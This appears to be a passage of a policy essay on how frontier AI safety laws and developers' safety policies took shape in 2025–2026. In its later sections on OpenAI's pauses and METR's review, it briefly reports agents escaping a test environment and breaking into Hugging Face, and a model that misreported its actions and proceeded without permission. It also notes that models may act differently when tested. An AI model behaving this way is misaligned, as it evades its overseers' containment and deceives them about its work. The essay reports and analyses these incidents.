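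Newsom also had to consider the industry. In his veto message, he pointed out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Gluck (2024) reports in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* that OpenAI opposed SB 1047. Nancy Pelosi, a former speaker of the US House of Representatives, also criticised the bill, while Elon Musk supported it. Anthropic offered to support it if legislators amended it, and Mowshowitz writes in *Guide to SB 1047* that the company was behind many of the final changes. Those changes did not win over Newsom. Overriding his veto would have required two-thirds of each house, including 54 votes in the Assembly, five more than the bill had received there.

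After the veto, Newsom appointed researchers to recommend a policy. They published a draft in March 2025 and a final report in June, which the Office of the Governor of California (2025) says took account of public feedback. In a passage quoted by the California State Senate, they wrote that evidence had grown, even since March, that models could help novices with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The report called for "targeted interventions". Wiener's office then revised SB 53 to follow the report more closely, according to Lima-Strong (2025).

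The report gave Newsom the evidence he had asked for. It also gave Wiener a good idea of what the governor would sign, which reduced the risk of another veto. But Wiener included a threshold based on company size in SB 53, even though the researchers had cautioned against such thresholds because small companies can build powerful models.

Legislators made further concessions on 5 September 2025, shortly before the final votes, according to a floor analysis by the California Legislature (2025). The amendments removed a requirement that independent audits begin in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also excluded contractors from the whistleblower protections and let developers keep their assessments of models used internally out of public view.

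Anthropic supported the amended bill. In a letter reprinted in the floor analysis, it contrasted SB 53's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, and said that it and many other developers already followed the practices the bill required. Anthropic therefore gave up little by supporting it. Meta and OpenAI were among the largest and most vocal opponents, according to Industry Insider, but they spoke favorably of the law after Newsom signed it. Meta called it "a positive step", and Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as "pleased" with it. By then they could no longer stop it, so these statements do not show that they would have agreed to it beforehand.

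Trade associations were less conciliatory. CCIA and the Chamber of Progress asked Newsom to veto SB 53, although their members include some of the companies that later welcomed it. This arrangement lets a company stay on good terms with the governor while its association keeps asking for further concessions. It also makes it harder for legislators to judge how much regulation the company would accept.

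### How New York's law changed

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025. The original version was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that this version banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required annual outside audits. Penalties could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

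Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing nearly all of this with California's text and reportedly threatened to veto the bill otherwise (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). She treated her proposal as a best offer, and the legislators said they could not accept it. The talks seemed to be at a stalemate (Route Fifty, *Hochul signs watered down AI regs*, 2025), but then both sides made concessions.

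The final law dropped the release ban, the audits and a section protecting whistleblowers. It cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The original act covered companies based on their spending on computing, which would have included start-ups with large investments and little income. The final law instead uses California's $500 million revenue threshold.

Legislators won back the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which also applies when a developer reasonably believes one has occurred. They also got a new oversight office with broad power to write further rules. Developers must file ownership details with the office and help fund it.

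In December 2025 Hochul signed the original act in return for a promise that legislators would amend it, and the amendments became law on 27 March 2026. For the three months in between, she depended on legislative leaders to deliver the votes. If their members had refused, the leaders would have broken the promise against their will, an involuntary defection, and the stricter original act would have remained law. Legislators had good reason to keep the promise because they would want similar deals with her on other bills.

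SB 53 helped both sides. Hochul could offer a text that another Democratic governor had signed and that developers would have to follow in California from 1 January 2026. Legislators knew she would struggle to offer less than California had. Alex Bores, who sponsored the act in the State Assembly, said the result proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". The act does go further than SB 53 on incident reports and penalties for repeat violations, but California protects whistleblowers at AI companies better.

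### OpenAI's letter to Newsom

While SB 53 was still before the legislature, OpenAI tried to use a commitment it had made in Europe to limit its obligations in California. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, wrote to Newsom on 11 August 2025, proposing that California treat a developer as compliant with state rules if it had signed a similar framework, such as the EU's Code of Practice, or made a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). OpenAI had announced that it would sign the Code and had already agreed to let the US government evaluate its models.

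Lehane argued that this would avoid duplication. He also said that national bodies could run tests that a state could not, because some require national security expertise and sensitive information. This is a reasonable argument for leaving such tests to Washington, but it is not a reason to exempt a developer from publishing a safety plan or reporting incidents to California.

Another weakness of the proposal was that either commitment would have been enough, so a developer could have skipped the EU Code and relied on a voluntary federal testing agreement that covered much less than SB 53. Lehane also wrote about developers signing a framework but not about them proving that they followed it. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, by the blogger nomadsvagabonds, called the letter an attempt at regulatory arbitrage, which means choosing the least demanding regulator.

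OpenAI used an international commitment to block a policy at home, which is almost the reverse of Putnam's synergistic linkage, where such a commitment helps to pass one. OpenAI gave up little by doing this, because it had its own commercial reasons to sign the Code.

SB 53 adopted a small part of the idea. California's Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's rules on incident reports if the federal standards are equivalent or stricter. A developer that chooses this option and then breaks the federal standard also violates California law. The EU Code does not qualify. OpenAI praised SB 53 for creating "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government", but it is not clear that its letter produced the provision. Anthropic had also said it would prefer federal rules. New York later copied the provision.

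### The moratorium and the executive order

Supporters of preemption had already failed once in Congress. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Republican senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn agreed in late June to shorten the ban to five years and exempt some laws, including those on child safety. Blackburn abandoned the compromise a day later, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban from the bill.

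Senators were less united than the vote suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove the ban once it was clear he had lost. The proposal offered states and safety advocates no federal safeguards in return for giving up existing state laws and the right to pass more, so they had no reason to accept it.

President Trump then tried to get a similar result without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order that directed the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws within 90 days and created a task force to challenge such laws in court. The order also directed the department to withhold some of a $42.5 billion broadband fund from states with such laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue, and some of Trump's supporters objected to the order.

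The order had little effect in its first months. The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026, but the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* found that the Commerce Department's review and work at two other agencies had stalled. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration still needed a court or Congress to override the state laws. In March it published a four-page framework recommending a national standard.

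### How each side used China

Lehane argued in his letter that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey American state laws and would benefit if those laws burdened their American competitors. He asked Newsom to imagine the Space Race if regulations had held back California's aerospace industry. The executive order also described the United States as being in a race with its adversaries.

This argument supports lighter rules more than federal ones, because a strict national law would also burden American companies and not Chinese ones. SB 53 also seems unlikely to slow developers much, since Anthropic said that many of them already did what the law required. The argument is stronger against a law that would delay releases.

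Other participants used China to argue that the laws should cover more developers. The trade associations opposing SB 53 objected to exempting small developers, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that such developers could build risky models. In New York, the original spending threshold would have covered more Chinese companies than a revenue threshold, because they generally have lower revenues than American ones.

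### What companies lose if Congress does nothing

Before California and New York passed AI safety laws, a developer that blocked a federal one faced no similar rules in the United States. Now it has to follow state laws, and more states may pass their own. This makes a federal law more attractive to developers, but only if it replaces the state laws.

Developers demand preemption in return for supporting a federal law because the law saves them money only if it replaces state laws that cost them more. Suppose a federal law would cost a developer $30 million a year. With no state laws, the developer saves that money by opposing it. If state laws already cost $40 million a year, a federal law that replaces them saves the developer $10 million a year. If the federal law leaves them in place, the developer could pay as much as $70 million a year, so it opposes the federal law.

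Each new state law gives developers more reason to make a deal on federal legislation, but it also makes legislators who want stronger safeguards harder to satisfy. These legislators can already rely on the rules in California and New York, so they will reject a federal law that replaces those rules with weaker ones.

How much developers would save also depends on how much the state laws differ. New York copied most of California's law, and Cooley concludes that companies can use largely the same approach to comply with both. The current laws are therefore less of a patchwork than frontier developers' lobbying suggests. Future laws are a bigger risk to them, especially if another state revives the audits or the release ban.

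### The federal bills of 2026

On 4 June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would have stopped states from regulating how companies build AI models, while letting them regulate how people use AI. In exchange, large developers would have had to hire licensed independent auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. Penalties could have reached $1 million per violation per day. The draft was stricter than SB 53 on both audits and penalties.

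The draft still drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said in ArcaMax that a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework yet for frontier safety, but thought its preemption would make it do more harm than good unless Congress changed it.

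Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into smaller bills. They introduced its main safety provisions on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, with four more sponsors from both parties, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. Trahan's office said the state frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined bill in December.

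Anthropic's own draft leaked in October. The Next Web reported that month that the draft would not have required evaluators to have a licence, and that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already in Congress. The draft's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage also appear in SB 53, where they define the risks a developer must plan for. The draft would have required the government to prove in court that harm on this scale was imminent before it could block a model. Anthropic seems to have misjudged how much supporters of stronger safeguards would give up, since it soon promised to rewrite the preemption wording.

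The midterm elections on 3 November changed whose support a bill would need. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Democrats also took full control of six more state governments, which made further state laws more likely.

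In early December, Transformer compared three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). One was Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before an advanced model is released, and the draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

Two-level bargaining would predict this, because the supporters of preemption lost their majority and preemption disappeared from the leading bills. But legislators also had other reasons to want stricter rules. Bullock dates the change in Washington's attitude to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities, and the Hugging Face break-in followed in July. Preemption could return, because Democrats will be four votes short of the 60 they usually need to end debate in the Senate,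 and Trump can veto any bill. Republicans can therefore still demand preemption in exchange for their votes.

### Lobbying, campaign money and public comments

Anthropic reported spending $3.53 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, and OpenAI reported $2.22 million. The disclosures list the subjects of lobbying but not the amount spent on each, so they do not show how much either company spent on preemption. Anthropic was also in disputes with the government over military use and exports that year. The totals exclude lobbying in Sacramento and Albany, where legislators wrote the two state laws.

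Companies and investors put much more money into elections. In August 2025 a political fund called Leading the Future started with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It favours national rules over state ones. The fund chose Bores, who was running for Congress, as its first target shortly before he and Hochul settled the final terms of the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

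Spending figures cannot show whether this money changed anyone's position. A donor may support a candidate who already agrees with it, and a company may spend most when it expects to lose. The threat of hostile advertising could have made New York legislators more willing to compromise, but Hochul's veto would have been reason enough. The industry's total spending would also be misleading, because Anthropic and the backers of Leading the Future were often paying for opposite results.

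Written comments to regulators give a more detailed record of what companies ask for. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from ten federal agencies. They removed mass mailings and comments shorter than two pages, which left 2,664. They used a language model to identify the sources each comment cited, checked its accuracy against comments they had labelled by hand, and compared kinds of commenter, adjusting for comment length.

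One study found little sign that companies were overwhelming regulators with technical information. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses. Trade associations cited more legal and government sources than individual companies did, so companies may be leaving the legal arguments to their associations.

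Commenters of all kinds cited their own organisations' work, but 38 of the 779 accounted for 55 per cent of these citations. More of the 38 were civil society groups than businesses. Tran and colleagues conclude that the risk of undue influence through self-citation comes from a small number of organisations rather than from industry as a whole.

They also describe businesses as advocates who rely on their status and experience more than on outside evidence. The data are not enough to support this description, because the researchers did not examine what each citation was for. A company can describe a practical problem accurately without citing anyone, and an advocacy group can cite many papers that all support its view.

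The study cannot measure influence either, because many of the proposals never became rules. Even an agency's reply to a comment is weak evidence that the comment influenced the rule. Tran and colleagues cite research on 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. The comments also don't cover private meetings or state legislatures, so they cannot explain why California dropped its audit requirement in September 2025.

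## Developers' own safety policies under competition

Under SB 53, California can fine a developer for breaking its own safety framework, but the developer still decides how much to promise in it. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. Each promised to test its models for dangerous capabilities and to protect or withhold models that have them. Keeping these promises puts a developer at a greater disadvantage when its rivals haven't made them.

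### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the British government's press release, each company would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in early 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a risk became intolerable, with advice from the company's home government where appropriate. In the strictest part, quoted by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, the companies agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

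The host governments, Britain and South Korea, had no law that could require any of this, so they could only get promises through a voluntary deal. A company risked little more than embarrassment by refusing, but it also gave up little by accepting, because it would set its own thresholds and judge whether its models had crossed them. Governments already knew that companies could neglect such promises without penalty. At the previous summit in Bletchley Park, four developers had agreed to let governments test models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of them had not yet given Britain's institute that access by late April 2024.

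Checking whether a company would stop work on a model is much harder than checking whether it has published a framework, which anyone can do. The people who would make the decision to stop were not negotiating in Seoul. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" propose changes to the framework, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body. Investors and customers have no vote on the framework but would bear much of the cost of a pause.

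### Clauses for less careful rivals

Anthropic and OpenAI both reserved the right to relax their safeguards if a rival was less careful. In 2023 Anthropic allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was building models recklessly, but it broadened the exception in 2024. In the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a footnote applies the exception if another developer reaches one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so creates a serious risk for the world. Anthropic then "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", on the grounds that its own models would add little to the danger. It would also have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

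OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2025) said it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would keep its own safeguards more protective.

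These conditions limit how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards, but its minimum still depends partly on its least careful rival. Suppose safeguards could be scored out of ten, and OpenAI normally required an 8. If a rival released a model with safeguards at 3, OpenAI might be allowed to drop to 4, even though its own model had not become any safer.

The clause was one of the main things critics objected to in the new framework, according to Fortune (2025). In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch called the document clearer than the old one but said it "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI had not specified how confident it must be that its safeguards work.

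Schelling's house buyer made a promise costly to break so that the seller would believe it. These clauses instead let the developer lower its safeguards without breaking its word. There is no sign that investors, staff or customers had refused a stricter promise, so the clauses look like a choice each company made in advance rather than involuntary defection.

### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

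In May 2025 Anthropic weakened its "ASL-3" standard, a package of safeguards for more dangerous models, so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people getting around a model's safeguards, and that few employees were capable of theft. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. Critics suspected that Anthropic had weakened the standard because it could not meet it in time. Anthropic's argument is plausible, but it would have been more convincing months before a release. If the critics are right, the cause was unfinished engineering work, not a refusal by constituents.

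The larger change came on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy dropped the company's commitment to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, but security strong enough to stop governments from stealing a model became a recommendation for the industry.

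Anthropic's main reason was that if it paused while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. One of its executives told TIME, in remarks reported by Semafor, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while "competitors are blazing ahead". Williams and Freund give another reason, which is that a company has an incentive not to admit it has reached a threshold that triggers expensive safeguards or a pause.

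A simple game shows when this reasoning holds. Two developers each choose whether to delay a model until they have a new safeguard. The table gives invented numbers for the value of each choice to one developer.

| | Rival delays | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 4 | 1 |
| Release, small advantage from going alone | 3 | 2 |
| Release, large advantage from going alone | 5 | 2 |

If the advantage is small, each developer does best by copying the other. An unconditional promise to delay is risky, but it is worth keeping a promise to delay if the rival also delays. Each developer mainly needs proof of what the other is doing.

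If the advantage is large, each developer does better by releasing whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if the rival delays, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival releases. Both therefore release and get 2, although they would have got 4 by delaying. Conditional promises fail too, since each developer gains by breaking its own. A penalty of 2 for releasing without the safeguard would make delaying the better choice in both cases, because a developer would then get 3 from releasing alone and nothing from releasing alongside its rival.

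Anthropic's new promises about "highly capable" models, which could replace its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress, depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay such a model until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses the lead. If all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match them, and delay if necessary. But if the race is close and one competitor is careless, which may be the most likely case, Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing".

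Anthropic's policy does give its board and the Trust more power when competitive pressure is greatest. If the company relies heavily on comparisons with rivals to justify going ahead, the board and the Trust must approve its risk report, which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could otherwise approve alone.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, maintained that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments if others did not adopt similar ones. In his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he conceded that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself "to the mast". A critic replying to the post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, said that no Anthropic employee had ever described the policy to them as conditional on other companies. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic was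 "basically giving up on hard commitments", though he preferred that it admit this openly rather than quietly break them later.

Williams and Freund, of the research group GovAI, first reacted negatively to Anthropic's policy change but became more positive. They already doubted that Anthropic would have paused, and they valued its new promise to publish risk reports every three to six months. They still worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency.

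Anthropic also chose to make the February change. Its leadership proposed it and the board approved it, and there is no evidence that investors or customers had vetoed the old policy. Competition changed the consequences of a pause, but Anthropic did not need its rivals' approval to keep the old policy. The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, since Anthropic no longer promises to stop if it cannot contain a risk, a promise that no government could make it keep.

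State and European law may not close this gap. Both companies now keep separate documents for their legal duties. OpenAI's, published in May 2026, covers California's law and the EU's Code of Practice (OpenAI, 2026). Practices that go beyond the law remain in its Preparedness Framework. If regulators can enforce only the legal document, a developer can still abandon its more ambitious promises without being fined.

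### OpenAI's pauses after the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI slowed down without a promise from its rivals to do the same. After its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then let the work resume case by case.

On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's Preparedness Framework. By 10 August it was pausing parts of its work on the model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber risks.

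In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, developers reward a model for good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. The company also said it would rework its Preparedness Framework and estimated that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the activity it covered.

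Further problems followed in September and led to further changes.

| 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Stopped the riskiest runs and began isolating research systems |
| 7 August | OpenAI found that Astra might be "Critical" for hacking | Monitored all use of Astra with tools |
| Late September | An agent in training got online and reached an outside chatbot | Paused training of its most capable models |
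| Late September | GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in alignment tests | Cancelled its release |
| October | OpenAI's own agents found flaws in almost every service with limited internet access | Resumed training without internet access |
| 16 November | California sued OpenAI | Published its new safety rules two days later |

OpenAI's statements about its motives do not quite agree. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company said the August measures were not solely a response to the break-in. But Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents* reports that OpenAI's head of research, Mia Glaese, told reporters that "everything that we're doing" was meant to prevent another such incident. The order of events supports both statements, since the first restrictions immediately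 followed the break-in and the extra monitoring of Astra followed the finding about its hacking ability.

Regulators could have influenced OpenAI before they took any formal action. SB 53 was already in force, and the European Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, although it did not question the company about the incidents until October. OpenAI may have tightened its rules partly to avoid fines or lawsuits, but it would have had good reason to do so without regulatory pressure, because it could not safely train models that kept getting out of their test environments.

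OpenAI's cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to interpret. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, told The Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest with users about what it had done and more willing to go ahead without asking permission. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), which quotes the interview, notes that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier and that the decision left Anthropic in a strong position. Competing only on speed would have pushed OpenAI to release the model anyway. Sam Altman called the decision part of the "normal course" of business, because the model would not have been good for users. An agent that misreports its work is also a bad product, so concern about customers may have influenced the decision as much as safety did.

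Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* shows that the ban on internet access during training dates from October, before California sued. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, sets out new safety rules that also build on changes made since July. The rules require a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before its release to customers. OpenAI also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can oversee the decisions. OpenAI is very unlikely to have developed all this in the two days after the lawsuit, though it may have published the rules with the case in mind.

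California alleges that the Hugging Face break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). OpenAI had admitted in August that its earlier monitoring did not cover every training run in which models used tools. The state could cite this as evidence of a gap in safeguards, while OpenAI could reply that it had focused on the runs it thought most dangerous. If the state wins, developers will have a stronger reason to contain models during training, whatever their own frameworks require.

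Two-level bargaining does little to explain the August and September pauses. Although OpenAI's investors were already worried about its revenue, there is no record that they demanded or blocked the changes. The company found its systems unsafe and repaired them, at considerable cost. Competition probably affected how it described the pauses. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports Anthropic's reply that its own guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require such a pause. Anthropic had itself found evidence that its models had breached real systems during tests.

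### What METR could and could not verify

Anthropic writes its own risk reports, and its policy requires outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that outsiders could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for a review. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they see everything except what the company must withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. They can publish criticism of the company as long as they do not reveal confidential information.

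METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026, examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. METR gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

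The reviewers could check Anthropic's reasoning against unpublished evidence. Some examples left out of the public report led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. This is a good argument for outside review, because the public report alone would have given readers too favourable a view.

METR was not confident, however, that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. More access to documents cannot fully solve this problem, since a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The low rating also depends on limits to the models' abilities, so it could stop being accurate as soon as Anthropic trains a stronger one, and a reviewer who visits every few months may notice too late.

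Anthropic's staff are another check. In July 2026 the company stopped promising to share unredacted risk reports with all staff who have regular clearance, and instead promised them to at least 200 employees. It cited the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth. Other staff still receive a lightly redacted version, but fewer people can now tell whether the redactions matter.

### Why developers asked for limits on everyone

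By August 2026, Axios reported, all the frontier developers were using the word "pacing" and had signed a joint letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. None had stopped developing models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He gave two reasons: AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and the agents in the Hugging Face break-in had been severely misaligned. He thought an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

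Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* describes Amodei's proposal. Each company would give independent evaluators permanent access to its work. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones where they could verify compliance.

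Permanent evaluators would provide the proof that conditional promises depend on. They could also observe training as it happened, which METR could not do by reviewing a finished report. But evaluators alone would not be enough if a developer could gain a large advantage by releasing first. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wrote that some useful forms of voluntary coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict output, and an agreement to slow down could look like such a restriction.

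Altman agreed with the essay and said that OpenAI would also accept evaluators with the same access as an employee. Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right", but didn't commit xAI to anything. Alberto Romero writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown. The developers could therefore start on Amodei's first step, but they lacked the government support he thought parts of the second would need.

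OpenAI also asked for binding rules. On 9 September, Lehane (2026) called in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* for mandatory national safety requirements and compatible international standards, including standards for when and how development should slow or stop. A year earlier he had asked California to accept federal or European commitments in place of its own rules. Now he wanted states to keep legislating until Congress acted, and he endorsed four more California bills. He said OpenAI had reconsidered some of them because of the recent jump in capabilities. He also listed SB 53 among the laws OpenAI had supported, without mentioning that the company had opposed it before Newsom signed it.

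OpenAI also had a commercial reason to want its rivals to bear the same costs, as it did when it asked for SB 53 to be strengthened. That motive does not make its safety arguments false. A developer that wants to be careful and one that wants to burden its rivals would both prefer a common rule to acting alone.

In November Amodei followed his essay with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposed principles for legislation and listed steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a joint standards body for early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

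### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that rules come to protect the companies they are supposed to govern. In October 2025, David Sacks, then at the White House, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups. On this view, large developers exaggerate the dangers of AI to obtain rules that only they can afford to follow. Chinese state media made a related accusation, calling Amodei's essay an attempt to hold back China through "regulatory monopolies".

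In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic academic case for suspicion of industry support for regulation, George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation because it can keep out competitors. One of his tests used the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. These looked like road safety rules, but powerful groups had apparently shaped them. Limits tended to be lower where railways were more exposed to competition from trucks, and higher where farmers owned more trucks.

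Later scholars asked for stronger proof of capture. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, Carpenter argues that researchers must show that policy moved away from the public interest, and that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. Evidence that the industry benefited is not enough. Sacks's accusation does not meet this standard. The revenue threshold in SB 53, which Anthropic supported, spares most of the start-ups he wanted to protect. His later complaint about Anthropic's draft federal law was stronger, because he pointed to a specific threshold that he thought too low.

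*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines a different kind of capture through interviews with 17 experts. They worried mainly that companies would bring about weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that favoured some goals over others. Fifteen mentioned companies' power to set the agenda. Their worry matches the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice, where developers asked for lighter duties and got some of them. The interviews don't establish how often such outcomes occur.

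The companies reply that they want rules for themselves and not for small competitors. Lehane wrote that the requirements should cover only the "handful of well-resourced laboratories" building the most capable systems, and that a federal law should not entrench incumbents. Amodei acknowledged in his essay that Anthropic's support for regulation had brought accusations of regulatory capture, and said that the company had tried to put "prudence over profit". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Sceptics can point to this sale, because warnings about powerful AI can also advertise the technology.

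Developers' motives are hard to observe, but the details of the rules they support can offer some evidence. If every developer had to buy an audit costing $10 million a year, the audit would take 0.1 per cent of revenue from a company earning $10 billion and 10 per cent from one earning $100 million. A developer that wanted protection from small rivals would favour this rule. One mainly concerned about safety should also accept an audit requirement that applied only to the most capable models, or a fee that rose with revenue.

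Limits on the pace of progress need a different test for regulatory capture. If every company had to improve its models at the same slow rate, today's leaders would stay ahead. A rule could instead stop any company from going beyond the current frontier without a safety case, while letting others catch up under the same safety standards. Anthropic and OpenAI would then lose part of their lead. If they supported such a rule, the charge of capture would be much weaker. Their opposition would be harder to interpret, because having more companies with frontier models could also increase the danger.

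A developer seeking protection from competitors would also prefer to choose and pay its own evaluators, and to sit on the body that writes their standards. It would gain less from evaluators whom a public authority appoints and who can report problems without the company's permission. The planned standards body could be an early test of how much control developers keep over evaluation. If its three founders let smaller developers and outside experts outvote them, they would find it hard to use the body to keep out competitors.

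## What users and business customers demand

Safety frameworks deal mostly with rare catastrophes. Users and business customers care more about what a model is like to work with every day, and they can stop paying if they dislike it. OpenAI publicly reversed several decisions about ChatGPT in 2025 and 2026, which shows how much their opinions count.

### The update that testers liked

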